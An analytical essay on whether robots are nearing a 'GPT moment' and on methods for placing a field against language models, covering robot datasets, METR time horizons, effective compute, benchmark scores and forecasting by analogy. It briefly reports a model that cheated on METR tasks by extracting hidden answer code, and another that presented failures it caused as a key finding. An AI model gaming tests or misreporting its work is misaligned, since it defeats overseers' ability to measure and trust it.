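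Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years depends heavily on what robots are compared with. Goldberg uses the largest recent models, but GPT-3 learned from much less text. It trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words, which a person reading 240 words a minute would finish in about 1,800 years. That is the fairer comparison for judging whether robots are near a GPT-3 moment, and it is less than a fiftieth of Goldberg's figure. Barnett and colleagues put the same text at tens of thousands of years because they counted the time to write it.

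In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sergey Levine about the gap in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a colleague of Goldberg's at Berkeley, estimated that his company's data was 10 to 100 times smaller than the sets used to train models on text and images together. He found the comparison difficult because one moment of robot footage is much like the next, so raw volume is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. He also said that nobody knows how much data a capable robot needs. His estimate differs from Goldberg's by a factor of at least a thousand, and most of that difference must come from what each chose to count.

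The numerator, the amount of robot training data, has also grown. In November 2025, three months after Goldberg's article, the robot software company Generalist announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces (Generalist, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*). By the following April the company had about half a million hours, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). The table converts these figures into years of 8,766 hours.

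| Collection | Hours | Years without a break | Share of 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's estimate, August 2025 | about 8,800 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Package-sorting robots of Ambi Robotics, over four years | about 193,000 | 22 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Generalist, April 2026 (Ars Technica) | about 500,000 | 57 | 1 in 1,800 |
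| GPT-3's training text, at reading speed | about 16 million | 1,800 | 1 in 56 |

In November 2025, Generalist was adding 10,000 hours of data a week. At that pace, it would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's target and about 30 years to match the reading time of GPT-3's text. Both figures are too high because the pace was rising, but they show how far the "gap" can shrink within months once companies pay for data.

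Hours of different kinds of data aren't interchangeable, though. Ambi's 22 years come from machines that sort parcels, which won't teach a robot to make a bed however much of it is recorded. Some of Generalist's recordings come from people using handheld grippers, so they aren't quite the robot data Goldberg had in mind. Generalist also found that quality and variety mattered more than volume. Its claim that robotics is "no longer limited by data" is therefore too strong, as its plans to collect much more data also suggest.

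### Do robots improve predictably with more data?

Generalist's more interesting result is a scaling law. The company trained models on different amounts of general data, gave each the same further training on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well they predicted the next movement. The error followed the formula

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of general training data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results for a given task. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α), whatever the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same form for text. So robots seem to have an objective that plays the part of next-token prediction, namely predicting the next action, and returns that a company can estimate in advance.

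Model size also mattered. Generalist's models with one billion parameters stopped improving as training data increased, while those with six and seven billion kept improving. In trials on real robots, models with more general training completed more tasks, even with only 5.6 hours of practice on the specific job. The best results, up to 99% success, still took more than 550 hours of that practice. This is a reason for caution about the curve. Error in predicted movement can fall smoothly while a robot keeps dropping things, and the high success rates came with a lot of task-specific data, which GPT-3 was famous for not needing.

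Tests in unfamiliar homes give better evidence of whether robots can generalize. Physical Intelligence has pointed out that even impressive robot demonstrations usually take place where developers collected the training data, or somewhere very similar. In April 2025 it presented π0.5, a model that could clean kitchens and bedrooms it had never been in, though the company called it "far from perfect". A year later, the company's *π0.7* (2026) reported that a new model could follow unfamiliar instructions and perform tasks absent from its training data. One robot folded laundry although the company had no folding data for that kind of robot.

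In September 2026, the robot maker Figure published results from a larger test. Its humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9%. That comparison is more useful than the 56% alone because it points to a cause. More data of the right kind made robots much better in places they had never seen. The analogy with language models can support a forecast only if this relation between data and performance holds for robots too.

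### Learning from a single demonstration

In August 2026, Chris Paxton hinted at a "GPT moment," based on robots that could copy a task after seeing it once. Two companies published such results that month, using different methods.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot model that receives one 3-to-12-second recording of a demonstration and then tries the task without further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. When the company gave it five minutes of recordings per task and ten small training steps, the rate rose to 83%. Generalist compares these figures with GPT-3's averages of roughly 45% with one example and 65% with many. The two sets of figures are not closely comparable, because GPT-3 was tested on a broad set of language tasks with no change to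 its parameters, while the robot's tasks were short and simple and the 83% involved training.

The result is important because Generalist had not trained the model to learn from demonstrations. The ability appeared after more than eight months of general pretraining. If the finding holds up elsewhere, robots differ less from language models in this respect than Paxton thought.

Skild AI trained its robot model to learn from a demonstration, which it argues is what pretraining should teach. In *Introducing S1*, the company says robotics has been stuck in the era of BERT, a 2018 Google language model that needed separate tuning for each use. It also questions what pretraining has achieved in robotics, because other researchers found that a robot model without pretraining can match a pretrained one if it gets enough practice on a single task.

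To test this, Skild trained two kinds of model on the same data with the same computing power. One received its tasks as written instructions and the other as a video of someone doing the task. On familiar tasks, with 1,000 hours of training data, the model given written instructions did better, succeeding 53% of the time compared with 43%. On unfamiliar tasks, with 100,000 hours, the model given a video succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 9% for the one given written instructions. So even 100,000 hours of robot data helped very little on unfamiliar tasks until the company changed what the model had to learn from the data. The hour counts in the table above don't capture this difference.

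The 66% is the success rate per step, and people stepped in after each failure so that the robot could attempt the next one. If steps succeeded independently at that rate and nobody helped, a robot would finish a ten-step task less than 2% of the time. Skild shows S1 potting a plant and cooking pancakes in runs of up to ten minutes, so it can sometimes do much better, but we can't tell from the average how often. With 2,000 practice demonstrations, an ordinary model overtook S1, reaching 86%.

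These results make a comparison with GPT-3 reasonable in one respect, because one model can now attempt many new tasks when given an example. The results come from tests that two companies ran themselves, on tasks they chose.

### Whether dexterity needs touch

Rodney Brooks thinks that most companies are collecting the wrong data. If so, a scaling law for that data would be irrelevant. He starts with the fields where learning from large amounts of data has worked. Engineers in those fields cut speech into short frames and separated the frequencies, built image networks to recognise a shape wherever it appears, and divided text into tokens, rather than feeding in raw signals. Much of this drew on older technologies for recording speech, pictures and writing so that other people could understand them later.

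No such technology exists to record what a hand feels and play it back to someone else, and Brooks believes that dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, and muscles and tendons sense force as well. He describes a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. Figure and Tesla were training humanoids mainly on video, and Brooks concludes that this would not make the robots dexterous. He expected the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Like Goldberg, he has a commercial stake, since his company builds wheeled robots for warehouses.

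Brooks pointed readers to a humanoid "Olympics" of fifteen household tasks proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, including spreading peanut butter and putting a key in a lock, using cameras and no force sensors. "I wildly underestimated what's possible," Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. His explanation is that a wrist camera can show a rubber fingertip bending or a slice of bread giving way under the knife, and a model can infer the force from that.

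This is strong evidence that such tasks don't require touch sensors, but much weaker evidence that robots are becoming generally dexterous. Physical Intelligence describes its method as fine-tuning its latest model for the challenges, and Holson explains that someone first steers the robot through each task hundreds of times. He warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make it fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times more data. Johansson's film is also weaker evidence that touch is necessary than Brooks suggests, because the woman with numb fingertips did light the match, though slowly and after many failed attempts. Touch may therefore matter most for speed and reliability, which are what a business would pay for.

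In the interview with Patel, Levine was not responding to Brooks and addresses a different problem. He argues that a robot only has to become useful enough for people to put it to work, because it can then gather data on the job and improve. He asks how much data it takes to start this "flywheel", and in 2025 he hoped that something would be in real use within a year or two. He says household work suits this approach because a robot that drops a shirt can pick it up and learn from the mistake, whereas a car that makes a mistake in traffic may hurt someone. People can also correct a robot by talking to it. His team improved an earlier model by standing next to the robot and telling it which object to pick up next.

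Patel objected that millions of people already use language models without any obvious flywheel. Levine replied that one exists but still depends on people, who study how the models behave in use and then adjust them, and that automating this process has proved difficult. His description is fair, but it concedes part of Patel's point. GPT-3 did not depend on a flywheel, since its training text existed before anyone thought of the model. If robots improve mainly through use, their progress will have a different cause from the progress between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the pace of deployment will limit how fast they learn.

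Goldberg agrees that robots doing real jobs are the best source of data, but doubts that learned models alone will get robots into those jobs. He points to the robotaxi company Waymo and to Ambi, which he co-founded. Both combine learning with conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of where an arm must move, so that their machines are reliable enough to do paid work while they collect data. The data collected this way starts narrow and broadens one skill at a time.

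A flywheel would do more to close Goldberg's gap than to meet Brooks's objection, because a million working robots without touch sensors would produce an enormous amount of video but no touch data. Levine's argument overcomes Brooks's objection only if cameras are enough, and Holson's challenges are so far the best reason to think they might be.

There are signs that the flywheel could start. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its newest models to outside developers (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Customers upload their own data, adapt a model to their robots and run it over the internet. This lets the models be used in more places, but it also shows that a new use still tends to begin with fresh data and fine-tuning, as it did for GPT-1.

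### Borrowing progress from language models

Robots can also use some of what language models have learned, whereas GPT-2 had no comparable source to draw on. Timothy B. Lee's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026) therefore dates the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google made RT-2 by training a language model that could also process images to produce robot movements. A robot built this way has information about roughly what a teapot is for before anyone shows it one. Part of the 100,000 years of reading and viewing therefore counts towards robots as well, so Goldberg's one-year figure understates how much they have learned from, although this material doesn't supply motor skills.

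Wang Xingxing's hopes for GPT-7 go further, because he expects a general language model to run the robot itself. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they must drive a robot's joints directly, and cannot control a humanoid unless someone has already trained a controller to move it. When they supervise such a controller, however, they can complete real navigation and handling tasks, and newer models are better at adjusting their plans.

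Another limit is speed. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that running a model and sending its commands over the internet takes time. A better language model would therefore help most with deciding what the robot should do next. The lower-level controller would still have to learn how to move the robot, which requires robot data that GPT-7 won't provide.

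## Measuring where a field stands against earlier models

Robots may improve for the same reasons that language models did, but how far along they are is a separate question. People usually call a system "GPT-2 level" based on an impression. Some have tried to use a number instead, such as the length of task a system can complete, a human age, an amount of computing power, a version number, or a benchmark score, but any of these can misplace a field by years.

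### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has worked out the most careful of these measures. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with a rate of 50%. The procedure has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set contained tasks that take a person anywhere from one second to 16 hours.
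2. It pays experienced professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
3. A model tries every task several times, about eight in the original study according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* and six now. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
4. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

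The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish those tasks several times faster. The success rate is an average, and a model's chances can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so the horizon reflects how long the work would take a freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project.

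METR originally estimated GPT-2's time horizon at two seconds. The table compares GPT-2 with some later models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Doublings since GPT-2, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | under 1 second | 0 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 4.2 |
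| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 1 hour (first estimate) | 14.4 |

The first and last rows come from different versions of the test. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because retesting them would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

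The newest values are also the least certain. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then corrected a mistake in its analysis. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take even the corrected figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The test has few very long tasks, the times humans need for them are more often guesses, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the test's tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

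METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

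### Turning two horizons into a lag

If two systems have horizons on comparable tasks, a simple formula gives the distance between them in time:

lag = T × log₂(H_leader / H_field)

Here T is the time the leader's horizon takes to double. If a field has a horizon of 1 minute and the leading language model has one of 16 minutes, the field is four doublings behind, because 16 is 2⁴. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so the lag is about 28 months.

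The result depends heavily on T. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's estimate of T for the period after 2023 at about 129 days, and at that pace the same four doublings take only 17 months. The formula estimates how long ago the leader was where the field is now, but the field may need more or less time than that to catch up.

We can test the formula on models whose dates we know. GPT-3's horizon was 2.2 doublings longer than GPT-2's, which at seven months per doubling predicts a gap of 15 months. OpenAI did announce the two models 15 months apart, but the match is partly luck, since METR's figures for the early models are rounded to whole seconds. From GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the formula gives 29 months, and the actual gap was 37. An error of eight months in three years is tolerable for a rough placing, but this is a lenient test because these models also helped to establish the seven-month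 trend.

However, doublings of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Three of the four doublings in the example above fall between 2 and 30 minutes, so a field at 2 minutes may be only slightly less capable than one at 16, even though the formula puts it 21 months behind.

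### Which tasks, and how reliably?

A field's horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. METR found similar exponential growth outside software, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares horizons between fields. In a preliminary version, the horizon for operating an ordinary computer through its screen was about a hundred times shorter than the horizons for software, mathematics contests and Tesla's self-driving system, which were roughly similar. By the lag formula, a factor of a hundred is 6.6 doublings, or almost four years.

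The research group Epoch AI used the same kind of computer task as an example. People took a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded 73% of the time, compared with a little over 40% for the best AI systems of the day. But the same systems could search texts that would take a person days to read.

GPT-2's time horizon depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics. If a person needs 15 minutes to write a page, then GPT-2's horizon for writing was 15 minutes, or 450 times its horizon for software. OpenAI's standard for "reasonable" was looser than METR's automatic scoring, but that can't explain all of such a large difference.

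Robots pose the same difficulty. Generalist's model succeeded 59% of the time at tasks it had seen once, in recordings of 3 to 12 seconds. If a person needs about as long as the recording, the model's horizon is around ten seconds, close to GPT-3's nine. Figure's humanoids finished 56% of their chores in unfamiliar homes. If a person takes five minutes to make a bed or tidy a living room, the humanoids' horizon is at least five minutes, almost five doublings longer. The two results were published within weeks of each other but are nearly three years apart on this scale. Training probably explains much of the gap, since Figure had trained its robots on recordings of household behaviour and Generalist's had only one demonstration. A horizon for "robots" should therefore be reported with how much practice the robots had.

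The comparison also depends on the success rate at which time horizons are measured. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. These differ by a factor of 5.5, or about 2.5 doublings. If someone measures a robot at 80%, because a factory would require at least that, and compares it with a language model's 50% horizon, they will place the robot about 17 months too far back.

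Using 80% for both avoids that mistake but can still give a different answer from using 50% for both. By the formula, the older model o3 was four months behind GPT-5 at 50% but just over two months behind at 80%. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons also varies. It was between 3 and 6 for the models from GPT-3 to GPT-5, but about 14 in the first estimates for Opus 4.6.

What about the reliability that a business would want? *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by H:

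p(t) = 2^(−t / H)

Given GPT-5's 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The measured horizon is 25 minutes, which is worse than a constant risk of failure would suggest. At 99%, the half-life model predicts about 2 minutes, while METR's own curve, extended to the same point, gives about 30 seconds. The 99% horizon is more relevant for many of the jobs people want robots to do, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

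### How far to trust a horizon

For a while, which model was ahead depended on a small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were that long. A company could have moved up the chart by improving on a handful of them.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Such an error mostly cancels out when two language models face the same tasks, because it shifts both horizons alike, but not when different groups of people time the programming tasks and the household chores. A factor of 2.3 corresponds to more than eight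 months of progress at the trend rate.

Cheating has become a larger problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted its attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

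A harder objection to answer is that benchmark tasks as a whole may not represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI models doing real research work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the horizons he derives from benchmarks are 33 times longer than the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google. Either gap is more than five doublings, or about three years of progress at the historical pace. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from other test scores because METR had not measured the newest models, so some of the gap may come from that estimation. But METR agrees about the direction. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

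A robot working in a kitchen faces messy tasks from the start, so comparing its success with a language model's success on tidy programming tasks makes robots look further behind than they are.

### Human ages and computing power

In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used the familiar scale of school ages, comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He then predicted when AI would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system able to do the work of an AI researcher.

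Aschenbrenner supported the age comparisons with a measure he called effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently the software uses it. He estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or a factor of roughly 30,000 to 1 million. Computing power and efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. He also counted "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out long tasks. He therefore expected another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler by 2027, and he called AGI by then "strikingly plausible".

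If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would increase 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold in the four or five years after GPT-4. That range overlaps with the earlier one but is lower, so unhobbling might have to make up the difference. Unhobbling is also the hardest of the three to measure.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the comparison of GPT-4 with a bright high-schooler the first "leap of faith" in the argument. This is a good objection because a person's abilities tend to develop together, while a model's don't. A high-schooler who can pass a college exam can usually also keep track of a week's homework and notice when an answer makes no sense, but a model's exam result is much weaker evidence of its other abilities. Robotics is an obvious example, since any preschooler can pick up a set of keys and GPT-4 cannot.

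In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more generally that no measure of AI ability has equal units. One degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. A benchmark may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. If so, nobody can say that the next jump will be "the same size" as the last one, whether it is measured in school years or test points. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example.

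Computing power at least has equal units, but it measures what goes into a model rather than how well the model performs. A scale based on it would put Skild AI's two robot models at the same stage, although one did far better than the other on unfamiliar tasks.

In December 2026, Aschenbrenner's date looks much better than his scale. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, which is close to what Aschenbrenner meant by AGI, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. In August, the most optimistic of them had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds largely because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR (2026) was more cautious in its own September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, the strongest model it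 had tested. It found the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer, and judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. He called the model jagged because it was at an expert's level in some parts of a job and well below a competent person's in others. No year of school or university matches that description, so it is hard to give these models an age. Aschenbrenner may still turn out to be right about 2027, even though the comparison that made his forecast famous no longer describes the models.

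### Version numbers and benchmark scores

Companies choose their models' version numbers, so the steps between versions need not be equal, although saying "robots are at GPT-3" suggests that they are. Aschenbrenner's range for the two steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 works out to a factor of about 180 to 1,000 in effective compute per step, but OpenAI was free to make the step to GPT-5 larger or smaller.

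GPT-5 felt like a smaller step to many people who followed the field closely. Two weeks after its release, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that developers had trained several models much larger than GPT-4, including GPT-5, without a very large jump in ability. Progress in 2025 had still been faster than usual, with horizons doubling about every 135 days, but OpenAI had already released much of the improvement under other names. GPT-5's horizon was only about half a doubling longer than that of o3, which was less than four months older, while even the half-version step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 had been two doublings.

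Benchmark scores avoid the naming problem. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, gives GPT-5.6 Sol 162 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, and Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, 166. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Which model was ahead depended on the subject, and the combined score doesn't show that.

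Small differences on the index don't mean much either, because a model's score can change even when the model doesn't. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's comparison, but by 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed it at 166. That two-point increase is half the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### Placing models by real work

Epoch AI has also tested whether AI models can do its employees' work. Its staff took 11 tasks from their jobs, such as planning a research project, designing a graphic and drafting a short article, and graded six models by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task to the model.

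In October the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failing score, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 crammed far too much into a chart, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from.

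The 65% probably also understates progress a little. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step. Models will always appear to fall short of the goal on a test that drops each task once they master it.

In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that again none of the six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. That gap is a rough figure, because the October round had only 11 tasks and people did the grading, but it is still much larger than two models with the same index score ought to show. Anyone who judges where a technology stands by its benchmark scores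 could make an error of the same size without noticing.

The newer models also show that version numbers are a poor guide to the size of an improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored 65% in October and GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same in November, while Anthropic's model rose from 65% to 82% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. The two rounds may not be exactly comparable.

Results on real work can also go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5. The claim that AI could do almost no freelance work to a professional standard was correct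 in late 2025 but badly out of date 13 months later.

How a claim about robots goes out of date depends on its phrasing. "Robots are at GPT-2" compares them to a fixed model, so the claim goes out of date only as robots improve. "Robots are three years behind language models" compares them to the best language model at the time, so it stays true only if robots improve as fast as language models, which were improving very fast in 2026.

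## Turning a stage into a date

Suppose robots really are level with GPT-2. That gives their position, but a date also requires a speed. People who say "GPT-2 now, ChatGPT soon" supply the speed without mentioning it, by assuming that robots will take as long over each step as language models did. Written out, the calculation is

arrival = date of the claim + (months from the named stage to ChatGPT) / r

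where r is the new technology's pace relative to language models. Leaving r out amounts to setting it to 1.

The table applies this to three 2026 judgments of which GPT stage robots had reached. Physical Intelligence placed them at the GPT-1 stage in April, The Information had placed them at GPT-2 by August, and the robots that copied a task from a single demonstration in August resemble GPT-3.

| Robots' stage | Date of placing | Months from stage to ChatGPT | Arrival at the same pace | At twice the pace | At half the pace |
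|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | April 2026 | 53 | September 2030 | mid-2028 | February 2035 |
| GPT-2 | August 2026 | 45 | May 2030 | mid-2028 | February 2034 |
| GPT-3 | August 2026 | 30 | February 2029 | November 2027 | August 2031 |

At the same pace, the three dates fall within 19 months of each other, and the GPT-1 and GPT-2 claims end up four months apart. All three dates are based on the same history, so their closeness is not independent confirmation. If the pace could be anywhere from half to twice as fast, the range runs from late 2027 to early 2035. There is little reason to assume exactly the same pace, since the shortage of robot data could slow progress and borrowing from language models could speed it up.

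The 45-month interval also depends on which events mark its start and end. Counting from GPT-2's full release in November 2019 shortens it by nine months and moves the GPT-2 date from May 2030 to August 2029. METR dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, so OpenAI already had a model of that generation for the last eight months of the interval. There is no reason to expect the same delay from a robot company.

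### One success has no margin of error

A forecaster would normally attach a range to a date. The usual measure of spread is the sample variance,

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)

where the xᵢ are the observed intervals, x̄ is their average and n is the number of them. With a single interval, the top and the bottom are both zero and the formula gives no answer. The time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT may be typical of new technologies or a freak, and studying GPT-2 more closely won't settle which.

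People also chose this analogy because its source succeeded. They don't compare robots to failed products such as the laserdisc. SAS's *Forecasting new products (Part 3)* (2014), a blog post by a company that sells forecasting software, observes that people don't like to predict that their own product will flop, so they tend to ignore similar products that failed or give them less weight than the successes.

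*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows how much comparable cases can change a forecast. Kahneman belonged to a small team designing a course on decision making for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long they would need to prepare a proposal for the Ministry of Education, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked a member with long experience of such projects to think of comparable teams. The man said that about 40% of them had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He added that the present team was probably below average, and it ended up taking eight years.

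The experienced member had known all this when he made his own estimate but hadn't used it. His answer gave both the share of teams that never finished and the time the others took. Anyone who copies a date from ChatGPT's timeline leaves out the possibility of never finishing, because they treat arrival as certain.

A source can also mislead if its own outcome isn't yet known. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, its officials relied only on the British port of Milford Haven, which they considered the most comparable site. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

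### Testing analogies on real conflicts

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether experts would forecast better when required to use their analogies properly. They chose eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each expert received a description of no more than two pages, with names disguised where necessary, and a list of three to six possible outcomes.

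Some experts picked the outcome they thought most likely. Others had to describe as many similar cases as they could, list the similarities and differences, rate each case's likeness to the conflict from 0 to 10, and say which possible outcome matched what had happened in it. Green and Armstrong then applied a fixed rule that took the outcome of each expert's highest-rated case as that expert's forecast. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) gives the final results, and the 2004 version gives the breakdown.

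| How the forecast was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Picking an outcome at random | 28% |
| Unaided expert judgment | 32% |
| Structured, from experts with one analogy | 38% |
| Structured, all experts | 46% |
| Structured, from experts with two or more analogies | 56% |
| Two or more analogies, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The unaided experts did hardly better than chance. Structured analogies did better than unaided judgment in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided experts were right 73% of the time and the structured forecasts 57%. Experts with five or more years of experience managing conflicts were slightly less accurate than the rest.

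In 22 cases, experts listed their analogies and then made a prediction that contradicted those analogies. Their predictions were right 25% of the time, while the fixed rule would have been right 45% of the time in the same cases. This is a good reason to choose the rule before seeing what it implies.

The difference between one analogy and several is the most relevant result for stage claims, but it supports only limited conclusions. The 60% figure rests on only 23 forecasts, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the groups at random. Someone who can recall three similar disputes probably knows more about disputes in general. When they pooled all 210 analogies instead of using each expert's closest one, accuracy fell to about 40%, so the gain came from having several cases to choose from, or from the kind of person who has them, not from averaging.

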